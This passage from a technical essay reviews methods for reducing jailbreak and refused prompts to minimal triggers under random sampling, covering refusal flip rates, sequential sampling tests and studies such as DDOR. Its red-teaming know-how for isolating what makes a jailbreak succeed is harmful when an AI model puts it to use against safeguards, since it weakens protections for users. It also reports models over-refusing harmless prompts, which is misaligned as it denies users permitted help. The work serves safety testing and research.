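A reducer for random failures needs a different target. Instead of asking whether a candidate $S$ reproduces the failure, it asks how often. The success rate $h(S)$ is the share of repeated samples in which the candidate produces the failure, and the tester estimates it by sampling the candidate $n$ times and counting. The reducer then looks for a small candidate whose rate is at least some threshold $\tau$. A result is 1-minimal at that threshold if

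$$h(S) \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad h(S \setminus \{c_i\}) < \tau \ \text{ for every } c_i \in S.$$

The minimal trigger depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. Suppose components 1, 3 and 5 together work 70% of the time, components 1 and 3 work 40% of the time, and no other pair or single component works more than 10% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, the minimal trigger is components 1, 3 and 5. With a threshold of 30%, it is components 1 and 3. Both results are correct, so a minimal trigger means little unless the tester also reports the threshold.

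The tester should set a fixed threshold before the reduction starts. Comparing each candidate only with the previous one can let the rate fall gradually. If the rule allows a 10% relative loss at each step, ten deletions can leave $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the original rate.

A success rate also depends on the model version, the system prompt, the sampling settings and the judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which attack or model is better rest on success rates that are not comparable. Within one reduction, the tester can avoid this problem by changing only the prompt.

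### Why the same prompt gets different replies

Most of the randomness is deliberate. At each step the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favors high-scoring tokens. Suppose a reply can plausibly start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, and the refusal token's score is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the reply starts with the answer token 27% of the time. This falls to 12% at 0.5 and about 3% at 0.3. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so the reply should start with the refusal token every time.

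In practice, replies can vary even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. *LLM-42* (2026) explains how this affects a model. To save time, a server processes several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch determines how the chip groups its additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on what other users send at that moment. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, their order can flip, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

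Fixing the random seed, the number that makes the software repeat its random draws, doesn't solve this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling, and that eliminating rounding differences requires software whose results don't depend on the batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that systems for running models have begun to adopt such software. An outside tester who reaches a model over the internet usually can't choose which software runs it.

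The usual formulas for success rates apply only to independent random draws. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, distinguishes tests that are flaky because of such draws from tests that are flaky because something in the program or its environment changes between runs. Samples at a temperature of 1 are probably close to independent. At a temperature of 0, five requests sent in the same second may share a batch and get the same reply, in which case they provide little more information than one. It helps to spread samples out over time and alternate between candidate prompts, so that a change in the service affects all the candidates equally.

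### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, a revised version of a December 2025 paper, measured how much this randomness affects refusals. The experiment tested 876 plainly worded harmful requests from two public benchmarks on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for 70,080 replies. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. A request "flipped" if its replies did not all get the same label.

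Over all 20 replies, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model. The next table shows the share of requests that flipped among the five replies at a single temperature.

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 5.1% | 9.2% | 4.9% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 15.4% | 9.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 20.1% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 12.6% | 18.4% |

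Some of the flips at temperature zero happened because the replies differed. Llama gave five identical replies, character for character, to 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. The judge caused other flips by sometimes labeling identical replies differently. Many flips were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped across all 20 replies fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

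A single sample still looks fairly reliable when measured by how often it agrees with the majority of repeated samples. For Llama, with a different judge, one reply agreed with the majority of all 20 for 92.5% of requests. One reply agreed with the majority of five for 98.7% of requests at a temperature of zero and 90.3% at 1.0. These figures are somewhat too high because the single reply is also counted when finding the majority. They are also averages over a set in which the model always refused most requests. A reduction is harder to judge from single samples because it removes text from a working prompt until the prompt stops working, so many of its candidates are near the border between working and failing. If a prompt works 60% of the time, one sample agrees with the majority only 60% of the time.

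Larsen tested small models and did not test jailbreaks, so the exact rates may not apply to a current flagship model given a long role-play prompt. But larger models can also give inconsistent results. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 90 prompts. For every model, repeated sampling revealed failures on prompts that had produced none in three samples at a temperature of zero.

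Lowering the temperature to zero would reduce the number of samples a reducer needs, but it can also change how often the failure occurs. A jailbreak that works 30% of the time at a temperature of 1 may never work at zero. Failures can also be more common at zero. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS 20B's failure rate fell from about 8% at zero to 3% at 0.8, though this counted incoherent text as well as harmful answers. It is safer to run the reduction at the temperature where the original failure occurred.

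### What goes wrong with one sample per candidate

A reducer that samples each candidate once can reject the deletion of irrelevant text because the model happened to refuse. In the earlier eight-sentence example, ddmin accepted four candidates on its way to sentences 3 and 6. If a prompt containing both sentences worked 60% of the time instead of always, the reducer would accept all four with a probability of only $0.6^4 \approx 13\%$. Otherwise it would put irrelevant text back at least once. It may get another chance to remove that text later, but if it caches results, it will reuse the unlucky refusal for the rest of the run.

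The reducer can also accept a deletion that makes the jailbreak fail almost every time. If the model still answers 5% of the time without sentence 3, a reducer that samples one response per candidate will accept this deletion 5% of the time. This mistake is less common but does more damage. Every later candidate lacks sentence 3 and nearly all of them get refusals, so the reducer stops early. It returns a prompt that rarely works and in which every remaining sentence looks essential.

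Taking several samples helps, but the tester then needs a rule for combining them. The table shows how often three simple rules accept a candidate after five independent samples.

| Rule | True rate 90% | 60% | 30% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five works | over 99% | 99% | 83% | 23% |
| At least three of five work | 99% | 68% | 16% | 0.1% |
| All five work | 59% | 8% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

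The lenient rule in the first row rarely loses a good candidate, but it accepts a nearly useless one 23% of the time. If a reduction tries ten such candidates, it has a 92% chance of accepting at least one. The strict rule in the last row almost never accepts a bad candidate, but it also rejects nearly everything else. For a jailbreak that works 30% of the time, it would reject the full prompt before the reduction began. The majority vote in the middle row, which Zhu and colleagues used at Amazon, is a reasonable compromise if the original failure occurs most of the time, but it isn't suitable if the failure occurs 30% of the time.

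### Switching from a lenient rule to a strict one

Programmers face the same choice with bugs that appear only on some runs. In *Test-case Reducers Are Underappreciated Debugging Tools*, Tratt describes a way to avoid it, using the example of a Python program that draws a random number and divides by zero about a third of the time. A test that requires the error on three runs in a row accepts this program only 3.6% of the time. Shrink Ray first checks that the original input passes the test, so the reduction will probably not start.

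Tratt therefore begins with a test that runs each input several times and accepts it if the error occurs at least once. With luck, the reducer deletes whatever makes the error intermittent. In the Python example, it could delete the random draw and leave a division by zero that fails on every run. But the lenient test also accepts inputs that trigger the error less often than before, and Tratt has often seen errors become rarer during a reduction. So Tratt occasionally runs the current input by hand and, when the error has become more frequent, switches to the strict test so that the reducer doesn't lose the improvement.

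The strict test can still occasionally accept an unreliable input. Tratt finds that this causes little trouble in practice and guesses that different sequences of deletions often lead to the same result, so a later test catches an earlier mistake. That seems plausible for a program with thousands of removable lines, on which a reducer may run hundreds of thousands of tests, but less so for a ten-sentence prompt, where few later tests remain to catch a mistake.

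The method also depends on there being some part of the prompt whose deletion makes the failure more frequent. This could be the case if part of the jailbreak's text provokes refusals. If every component adds a little to the success rate, no deletion will raise it, and the tester will never have a reason to switch.

### Sampling until the evidence is strong enough

Drawing the same number of samples for every candidate is wasteful because many candidates are easy to classify. If the first three replies are all harmful answers, a fourth and fifth add little. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a test that checks the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough to support a decision.

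The tester chooses a low rate $p_0$ that is clearly unacceptable and a higher rate $p_1$ that is clearly good enough. The tester also sets two error limits. The first, $\alpha$, is the chance of accepting a candidate whose true rate is $p_0$, and the second, $\beta$, is the chance of rejecting one whose true rate is $p_1$. After $s$ harmful answers and $f$ other replies, the test computes how much more likely this result would be at the higher rate than at the lower one:

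$$
\Lambda = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{s} \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{f}.
$$

It then applies this rule:

- Accept the candidate if $\Lambda \ge \dfrac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$.
- Reject it if $\Lambda \le \dfrac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$.
- Otherwise, take another sample.

A test that distinguishes a 10% rate from a 30% rate, with a 5% chance of error each way, has thresholds of $0.95/0.05 = 19$ and $0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$. Each harmful answer multiplies $\Lambda$ by $0.3/0.1 = 3$, and each other reply multiplies it by $0.7/0.9 \approx 0.78$. The test therefore accepts after three harmful answers in a row, when $\Lambda$ reaches 27, and rejects after twelve other replies in a row, when it falls to 0.049. One harmful answer offsets about four other replies, as the table shows for mixed results.

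| Harmful answers so far | Accept if other replies number at most | Reject once other replies reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 |
| 1 | – | 17 |
| 2 | – | 21 |
| 3 | 1 | 25 |
| 4 | 5 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 34 |

The test takes about 20 samples on average if the true rate is 30% and about 25 if it is 10%. A test with a fixed number of samples needs 41 for the same error limits. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer samples on average at either of those true rates. The thresholds are approximate because the last sample usually moves $\Lambda$ past a threshold rather than exactly to it. According to *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), the two actual error rates still sum to at most $\alpha + \beta$, which is 10% here.

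Candidates whose true rate lies between $p_0$ and $p_1$ need more samples. At a true rate of about 19%, the test needs nearly 40 samples on average and accepts the candidate about half the time. The tester has to find either decision tolerable in that range. Moving $p_0$ and $p_1$ closer together narrows the range but requires more samples.

Repeated sampling can be expensive. *AgentAssay* (2026), which adapts Wald's test to AI agents, puts the price of one trial at between 1 cent and 1 dollar. At 25 samples for each of 16 candidates, a reduction would cost between 4 and 400 dollars. Taking five samples and adding a few more only if the result looks disappointing can save money, but it raises the chance of accepting a bad candidate. *Are We Testing Too Much* (2026) argues that, in general, early stopping is reliable only with a rule designed for it, such as Wald's.

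### Many candidates and lucky winners

The 5% error limit applies to each candidate, but a reduction tests many. The chance of at least one false acceptance therefore grows with the number of bad candidates, as it does with a judge's mistakes. With 20 bad candidates, each with a true rate of 10%, that chance reaches $1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$.

The tester can compensate by dividing the limit by the number of candidates. Setting $\alpha$ to $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ keeps the chance of any false acceptance to about 5%. The upper threshold rises from 19 to 380, so accepting a candidate now requires six harmful answers in a row. The lower threshold hardly changes, and twelve non-harmful replies in a row still lead to rejection. Bad candidates therefore need only slightly more samples than before, about 27 on average. Good candidates need nearly 40, twice as many as before, but a reduction usually accepts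 only a few of them.

Groce and Holmes, in *Practical Automatic Lightweight Nondeterminism and Flaky Test Detection and Debugging for Python*, compare the problem to publication bias in science. If journals print only positive results, some of the treatments they report as effective will have succeeded by chance. A reducer likewise builds only on candidates that passed its check, including any that passed by chance. Groce and Holmes report that, in their experience, delta debugging can turn a test that nearly always fails into one that fails once in 10 or 20 runs.

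One demonstration used a 287-step test of redis-py, a Python library for using the Redis database. The test behaved inconsistently about half the time, and the goal was to shorten it while preserving that behavior. Ordinary delta debugging cut it to 16 steps in 38 seconds, but the short version showed the behavior only 24% of the time. Requiring each candidate to show the behavior in at least half of 100 runs took over 2,000 seconds and ended with an even lower rate.

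The solution was to require ten successful rounds in a row, each with ten runs of which at least half had to show the behavior. In just over ten minutes, this produced a 14-step test that showed the behavior at a higher rate. It was faster because most bad candidates fail in the first round or two, so the remaining runs are skipped. It is also much stricter than a single round of 100 runs, since a candidate with a true rate of 45% passes the single round about 18% of the time but passes all ten rounds only about 0.1% of the time. But a good candidate with a true rate of 60% passes all ten rounds only 16% of the time, so the reducer may leave in text that it could have removed.

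Even when a tester correctly picks the best candidate, its measured rate is likely to be too high. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true rate of 20%, and the tester samples each one ten times and picks the one with the highest measured rate. That rate will be about 45% on average, because the tester picked the candidate partly for its luck. The same bias affects a reducer that remembers the highest rate so far and rejects anything lower. A lucky early score can make it reject later candidates that are equally good.

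The remedy is to retest the final prompt on fresh samples and ignore the samples that led to its selection. The retest should include the bare request, the final prompt, and each version of the final prompt with one component missing, which makes five prompts if the final prompt has three components. Broadwater found that failure rate estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt, so 50 samples of each, or 250 in total, would be enough.

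Fifty samples are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. If 15 of 50 replies are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 19% to 44%. If none are, the rate could still be as high as 7%. The retest can therefore show that removing a component cuts the rate from 30% to almost nothing, but it can't reliably detect a fall from 30% to 20%. A tester who needs a more precise figure can keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends for describing a model's performance.

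### Reductions that made a failure more reliable

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, published in July 2026, tested similar ideas on simulations of two software-controlled systems. One was the program that assigns elevators to passengers in buildings equipped by the manufacturer Orona. It searches for good assignments partly at random, so the same day of traffic can produce different waiting times. The other was a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers around a track. The randomness in the robot tests came from the simulator, delays in processing camera images, and communication between the robot's parts.

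The researchers compared three algorithms:

- The basic version runs every candidate 30 times. It accepts a candidate only if statistical tests find that the original failure occurs about as often as before, or more often, and has similar characteristics.
- The optimized version runs a candidate once and provisionally accepts it if the result resembles the original failure. If not, it runs the candidate 30 times. If the failure is still missing, it goes back through earlier candidates until it finds one that passes the full check. It also gives the final result the full check.
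- The environment-aware version first tries to start the simulation from a quiet moment shortly before the failure, such as when all the elevators are standing still. It then continues like the optimized version.

The savings matter because simulating one full day of elevator traffic took between 224 and 369 seconds, so 30 runs would take two to three hours. Each algorithm ran ten times on six elevator scenarios and three robot tracks. The optimized version had a shorter median running time than the basic one in all nine cases, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. It also tended to produce shorter inputs, significantly so in five cases. Looking for quiet moments helped in one elevator scenario and made little difference in most others. In one scenario it slowed the reduction by about 43 minutes on average.

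In every elevator scenario, the reduced inputs reproduced the failure more often than the original input did. With the optimized version, the failure occurred in every run in three of the scenarios, and the median failure rate was 100% on two of the robot tracks and above 80% on the third. The researchers suggest that a long simulation gives random differences more time to accumulate before the failure, so cutting the early part leaves fewer chances for the run to take another course.

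The acceptance rule probably contributed to this. It rejects candidates that reproduce the failure much less often than the original and accepts those that reproduce it more often, so it favors inputs that reproduce the failure reliably, whatever the reason. In the redis-py example, reduction without such a rule halved the reproduction rate.

This explanation applies only partly to prompts. A simulated robot must drive through the earlier sections of the track to reach the point of failure, and each section adds randomness. A model processes its whole prompt without random sampling, which starts only with the reply. Deleting a paragraph from the prompt therefore doesn't remove any random draws unless it also shortens the reply.

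Deletion could also make a jailbreak more reliable by removing text that sometimes provokes a refusal. In Larsen's experiment, requests with several sentences were somewhat less stable than others, though the correlation was weak and may reflect the subject of the requests more than their length. But the role-play experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that many components each raise the success rate a little, so removing them would gradually lower it, and a short prompt might work less often than the original.

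Which effect is stronger probably varies from one jailbreak to the next. A tester can find out by sampling the full and reduced prompts 50 times each, alternating between them. This would usually detect a rise from 30% to 60% but miss most rises from 30% to 40%.

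## What reduction has found in prompts to language models

Few published studies that reduce prompts have sampled each result close to 50 times. The closest to a jailbreak reduction is Zhou and colleagues' June 2026 study of overrefusal, but its reducer samples each candidate only once. Two other studies, one of business prompts and one of worked examples, repeat their tests but do not address safety.

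### Shrinking refused prompts

Zhou and colleagues' tool, DDOR, starts from a prompt that the target model has refused. It runs ddmin on the sentences, without the step that tests each chunk alone, and keeps a shorter prompt whenever the model still refuses it. When only one sentence is left, DDOR splits it into words at the spaces and continues reducing. If the refusal depends on two sentences, DDOR returns both in full.

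The study used six models from 2025 and two sets of prompts that sound dangerous but are mostly harmless. XSTest prompts average about eight words, and DDOR needed an average of 10.6 model calls to reduce each one. OR-Bench-Hard-1K prompts average 18 words and took 17.7 calls. That is roughly one call per word, so cutting big blocks first saves few calls on prompts this short. The candidate prompts DDOR tested were on average a little over half as long as the originals, so a reduction used about six times as many prompt tokens as the original prompt contained on XSTest and nine times as many on OR-Bench.

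The number of calls also suggests that most triggers contain several words. If one word caused each refusal, DDOR would need at most six calls on an eight-word prompt, but it averaged 10.6.

DDOR needs few calls partly because it samples each candidate only once, at temperature zero. With 25 samples per candidate, the average OR-Bench reduction would take about 440 calls. But one sample is not always enough, even at temperature zero. In Larsen's experiment, 5% to 12% of requests got inconsistent labels at that setting, so some of DDOR's deletions may be based on a chance refusal. Errors by DDOR's refusal detector are less of a worry, since it agreed closely with human raters.

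### What the triggers have in common

Reducing OR-Bench prompts on GPT-5 produced 994 minimal triggers, one per prompt. Zhou and colleagues represented each trigger as a vector that reflects its meaning, then clustered the vectors into 15 groups, using a standard measure of cluster quality to choose the number. GPT-5 named the groups, which fall into six categories.

| Category | Groups | Triggers | Share | Example |
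|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit activity | Illegal behavior, unauthorized access, evasion | 278 | 28% | "disabling car's alarm" |
| Cybersecurity | Malware simulation, data surveillance, vulnerabilities | 243 | 24% | "fake ransomware" |
| Information manipulation | Misinformation, political manipulation | 147 | 15% | "veil the truth?" |
| Fraud and forgery | Financial concealment, fake documents | 120 | 12% | "making novelty IDs" |
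| Violence and weapons | Bomb threats, explosives, violence, gun manufacturing | 117 | 12% | "bomb-like prop" |
| Chemical substances | Drug and chemical handling | 89 | 9% | "obtain drugs" |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that DDOR finds what a model's safety mechanisms react to rather than arbitrary words. That is probably true, but the clusters are weak evidence for it. The benchmark consists of prompts that sound dangerous, so even random fragments would often be about crime or weapons. A better check would compare the triggers with random fragments of the same length from the same prompts.

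Some of the leftover words seem to have little to do with safety. The study lists 30 example triggers, and nine of them end in a question mark, including "loud explosion purposes?" and "cover security cameras activities?" Because DDOR splits sentences at the spaces, a question mark is part of the last word and can't be deleted separately. Perhaps "purposes?" survived only because of its question mark, since the model might have responded with a clarifying question if the mark were missing. Treating punctuation as a separate component would show whether this is the reason.

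*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) offers one explanation for why a few words can be enough. Training examples of refusals often begin with a stock statement and then give a reason. The study compared models trained on both parts with models trained on the reason alone, mainly using Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting single risky words from a prompt changed the start of the reply more in models trained on both parts. Models trained on the reason alone were sensitive to longer, more informative passages. In another experiment, the stock statement appeared only in replies that contained a chosen keyword, about 51 of 256. The study concludes that mistaken refusals depend both on how uniform the stock wording is and on its association with particular words.

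*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses "trigger" for almost the opposite part of a prompt. It removes the explicitly harmful words from harmful training examples and calls what is left the trigger. In the model's internal representations, harmless queries it refused were closer to these triggers than those it answered. DDOR tends to delete this kind of neutral wording. Both findings can be right. If the risky words in a prompt are enough to cause a refusal, a reducer can delete the neutral wording even if that wording also makes a refusal more likely.

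### Putting triggers into new prompts

A trigger that matters should also cause refusals in other prompts. To test this, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write new prompts that used the words of one or more triggers for a harmless purpose. The words could appear in any order and didn't have to be next to each other. Triggers used together came from the same subject area, because combinations such as "intimate purposes" and "for card leaks" produced incoherent text. Two other models then rated each prompt's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Zhou and colleagues kept only prompts with an average rating between 1.5 and 3.5 and no rating of 5.

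They varied the number of triggers on one model, Qwen3-30B:

| Triggers per prompt | Prompts written | Prompts kept | Share kept | Share of kept prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,170 | 352 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 2 | 3,660 | 984 | 27% | 37.9% |
| 3 | 5,960 | 694 | 12% | 31.1% |

The first row is the most informative for interpreting minimal triggers. These fragments had caused refusals on their own, yet Qwen3-30B answered 70% of the new prompts that contained one. It refused the other 30%, which is about the same as its refusal rate on the original OR-Bench prompts (29.4%). Some of the triggers may have come from chance refusals, and scattering a trigger's words through a sentence may have weakened it. But the simplest explanation is that harmless context often prevents the refusal. A minimal trigger that causes a refusal on its own may therefore not cause one inside a longer prompt.

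Two triggers worked better than one. Three did worse than two, probably because the filter removed 88% of the three-trigger prompts, which had higher harmfulness ratings, and presumably kept the mildest. The table therefore can't show whether a third trigger makes a refusal more or less likely among equally harmful prompts.

With two triggers per prompt, the new prompts drew more refusals from all six models than the original benchmark did. They also drew more refusals than prompts from a simpler method, which used the same filter but rewrote whole prompts without looking for a trigger.

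| Model | Original prompts refused | Whole prompts rewritten | New prompts with two triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 70.3% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 17.3% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | 12.1% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.2% | 61.6% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.4% | 43.3% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 44.1% | 48.2% | 56.4% |

The comparison with rewritten prompts is better evidence than the clusters are that the models react to something in the triggers. The gain over the original prompts averages a modest 8 percentage points. This may understate the effect, because some of the original prompts are actually harmful and the models were right to refuse them.

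Triggers taken from harmful prompts also caused mistaken refusals. Zhou and colleagues reduced prompts from the safety test set S-Eval to their triggers, then used these to build harmless prompts. The six models tested refused between 39% and 73% of the harmless prompts. Aider, a finished coding product running on GPT-5-mini, also refused 191 of 482 harmless prompts about software (40%).

### Causing a refusal and preventing one

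DDOR searches for the smallest part of a prompt that still causes a refusal, and it may delete anything, including the request itself. A jailbreak reducer instead keeps the request and searches for the smallest set of surrounding components that still prevents a refusal, similar to Zeller's search for the compiler options that stopped GCC from crashing.

Removing a reassuring explanation from a harmless prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, so DDOR can accept the deletion and keep cutting. But if a reducer removes a sentence that was keeping the model from refusing a harmful request, the refusal returns and the reducer has to restore the sentence. Jailbreaks may therefore shrink less than refused harmless prompts. The role-play experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues are consistent with this, since each part of the prompt raised the rate of harmful answers, but nobody has tested it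 by reducing both kinds of prompt.

DDOR's results also can't show how much surrounding text could hide a harmful request. Qwen3-30B correctly answered most of the new prompts that contained one trigger, because those prompts were harmless. A jailbreak has to get the model to answer a request that is still harmful in context.

A tester could combine the two methods by running DDOR on the bare request to find which of its words are enough for a refusal, then running a jailbreak reducer on the text around it. If the jailbreak rewords the request, comparing the two results would show whether it works simply by avoiding those words. The second step has a precedent in *JailbreakLens* (2024), a visual tool that uses GPT-4 to sort a jailbreak's sentences into component types, then alters components to compare the effects.

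### Asking the model which sentences it used

Zhu and colleagues at Amazon reduced prompts far longer than DDOR's, so they first had the model point out the passages it had relied on. Their software wraps each sentence or paragraph in a pair of markers with a unique code computed from the enclosed text. The prompt instructs the model to quote the passages it uses in its reasoning, along with their codes. The software can then recompute the code from each quotation to check that the model copied it exactly. The reducer works only on the cited passages.

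This saves tests only if the cited passages are the ones that affected the answer. Models sometimes give plausible explanations that don't match how they reached an answer, so Zhu and colleagues checked the citations by experiment. They described an invented family in sentences about who was married to whom and who was whose parent, then asked 11 models questions that required up to five of these facts. They changed the text according to what each model had cited and asked each question ten times per version.

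| Text the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All passages | 100% for nine models, 88% and 72% for the other two |
| All passages except the cited ones | 0% to 5% for ten models, 23% for the other |
| Only the cited passages | 100% for every model |
| The cited passages and a random part of the rest | 78% to 100% |
| No passages | 0% for every model |

Llama 4 Maverick, the model that scored 23% without the passages it had cited, had found a longer chain of relationships in the family tree. In reduction terms, two sets of facts were each sufficient for the answer, and the model cited only one.

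Deleting irrelevant text also made one model, Amazon's Nova Lite, more reliable. It answered 72% of the questions correctly with the full text, 85% with 95% of the uncited passages removed, and 100% with only the cited passages. So a reduced prompt can produce a behavior more often than the full one.

The citations were accurate in this experiment, but the task suited citation unusually well because each answer followed from a few stated facts. A model may be less likely to cite sentences that influence its reply by assigning a role or setting a tone, and those sentences may matter most in a jailbreak. The markers and the instruction to cite also add text to the prompt, so the tester would have to check that the marked version still gets a harmful answer.

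To test a group of cited passages, Zhu and colleagues begin the model's reply with quotations from only those passages and let the model continue. They repeat this $N$ times and count the group as causing the failure if more than $K$ replies are wrong. Beginning the reply for the model doesn't suit jailbreaks, because a model may refuse less often when it continues a reply than when it starts one.

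One laboratory test used a family description of 42 passages, with false relationships added. A wrong answer cited 13 passages, which the reducer cut to 7. Those 7 included the false relationships, although the questions didn't ask about them directly. A 1-minimal result like this presumably also contains some true facts, because the model needs them to get from the question to the error.

The second test came from a real system that compares signed contracts with the data employees have entered from them. The system kept reporting that identical account numbers differed. The input had 502 marked paragraphs, of which the model cited 21. After 28 runs, the reducer cut these to three: an instruction, a piece of the contract and a piece of the data. The instruction was that a "12-digit account ID should strictly match", but one of the two numbers contained hyphens. The developers changed the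 instruction to allow for different formats, and the error disappeared.

The model's citations narrowed 502 paragraphs to 21 before the reducer ran any tests. That is why 28 runs were enough, but the reducer could never have found a cause that the model didn't cite. The account-number error was also easy to reduce because it occurred every time.

### When most replies are wrong

For failures that come and go, Zhu and colleagues use a statistical score and no deletion at all. They run the same prompt at least ten times. If nobody knows the right answer, they treat the most common answer as correct and the others as failures. Each passage $s$ then gets a score:

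$$
\text{score}(s) = \frac{|R_f^s|}{|R_f|} - \frac{|R_p^s|}{|R_p|}.
$$

$R_f$ is the set of runs with a wrong answer, and $R_p$ is the set with a right answer. $R_f^s$ and $R_p^s$ are the runs in each set that cite passage $s$. The score is 1 for a passage cited in every wrong run and no right run, and $-1$ for a passage cited only in the right runs. A score of $-1$ suggests that the model answers wrongly when it overlooks the passage.

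They used this score when the contract system gave three different answers about how much a customer had agreed to spend. The most common answer appeared in six of ten runs. Two passages had high scores. One was an instruction to look for the amount in the main contract or its amendments, which didn't specify which to use if they disagreed. After an AI coding tool added a sentence giving amendments priority, all ten runs were correct. But ten runs are few, and a prompt that works 74% of the time would also produce ten correct answers in a row about once in 20 attempts.

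The majority rule fails if the model is usually wrong. In the paper's illustration, a model answers a question about the rules of a cloud service. Seven runs answer "yes" and three answer "no", so the rule labels "yes" as correct. But an earlier example using the same question explains that "yes" is wrong and comes from an outdated sentence in the documentation. The rule would fail in the same way on a jailbreak that works most of the time, labeling the harmful answer as correct and the refusals as failures. Jailbreak testers don't need a vote because they already know that the model should refuse.

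With real labels, the score could still help when a jailbreak works only some of the time. The tester could compare which components the model cites when it answers and when it refuses. This would show only a correlation, since a model might cite a role-play instruction because it has already begun to follow it. The tester would still have to delete the instruction to find out whether it makes a harmful answer more likely.

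### Shortening a worked example

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, from September 2026, applied ddmin to a working prompt for translating programming requests into logical formulas. The prompt includes a worked example of 1,749 characters, which the reducer tried to shorten without changing the model's output on two new tasks. It kept a deletion only if the model reproduced the original formulas for both tasks in two consecutive rounds. If the second round differed, the test counted as unresolved and the reducer restored the text.

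Every accepted deletion required four matching replies. The study doesn't report the total number of model calls, so its compute use is hard to compare with DDOR's.

Across six open models and two temperatures, the reducer removed an average of 65.3% of the characters, ranging from 38.4% on Mistral Small 24B to 87.3% on Llama 3.3 70B. It removed 72.6% of the notes explaining how one request related to the next, but only 42.6% of the labels that identified each request. Constraints and formulas also survived more often than the notes. Results varied widely between runs, and they all come from a single example.

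Some reduced prompts passed the test twice but were still unreliable. When the study sampled each result ten more times, four of the six models matched the original output every time at temperature zero, and three did at 0.5. Such failures are expected, because a prompt that works 90% of the time passes two rounds in a row 81% of the time.

Larger models generally needed less of the example. Each additional 10 billion parameters was associated with removing another 4.3 percentage points of the text, and size explained 54% of the variation. Model family explained 91%, which the study takes as evidence that architecture and training matter more than size. But each of the six "families" was a single model run at two temperatures, so the 91% shows only that two runs of the same model tend to give similar results.

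The study also tested each reduced prompt on the five other models, for a total of 30 pairs. At temperature zero, 22 pairs produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78%. The shortest prompts tended to transfer worst. Gemma 2 9B's reduced prompt, about 90 tokens long, worked on all five other models with an average accuracy of 97%. Llama 3.3 70B's was 29 tokens long and had about half that average accuracy.

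With Qwen 2.5 32B, reducing the same text at two temperatures gave very different results: 63 tokens that no other model could use at temperature zero, and 97 tokens that all five could use, with an average accuracy of 93%, at 0.5. To find out which models share a jailbreak, a tester should therefore try both the full and reduced prompts on each model. If the full prompt works on a second model but the reduced one fails, the reducer may have deleted text that was necessary for the jailbreak to work on that model but not on the first.

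### How much of the text is necessary

DDOR reduces prompts to far shorter triggers. Its 30 printed examples are one to four words long, with an average of 2.7. Attack suffixes, the strings that automated attacks add after a harmful request, contain much less that a tester can remove. On older open models, Mu and colleagues could shorten 30-token suffixes by only 7.5% on average.

| Study | Text reduced | Before | After | Share left |
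|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Contract-checking prompt | 502 paragraphs | 3 paragraphs | 0.6% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Refused OR-Bench prompts | 18 words on average | About 3 words in the printed examples | About 15% |
| *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* | Worked example | 1,749 characters | 607 characters on average | 35% |
| Mu and colleagues | Attack suffixes | 30 tokens | About 28 tokens | 92.5% |

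The percentages in the second and fourth rows have different denominators, so they don't show that preventing a refusal takes six times as much text as causing one. DDOR counts the whole prompt and can delete the request, whereas the suffix figure covers only the text added to the request. One study also counts words, while the other counts tokens. DDOR's 15% comes from examples its developers chose to print, which may be shorter or clearer than most.

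The texts also have different origins. An optimization program chose the suffix's tokens for their effect on the model, so the suffix had little padding. The OR-Bench prompts are ordinary sentences and contain many words, such as "the" and "how", that are there for grammar. A jailbreak written by a person probably has an amount of padding between the two, since its author may have added whole paragraphs without checking whether they helped.

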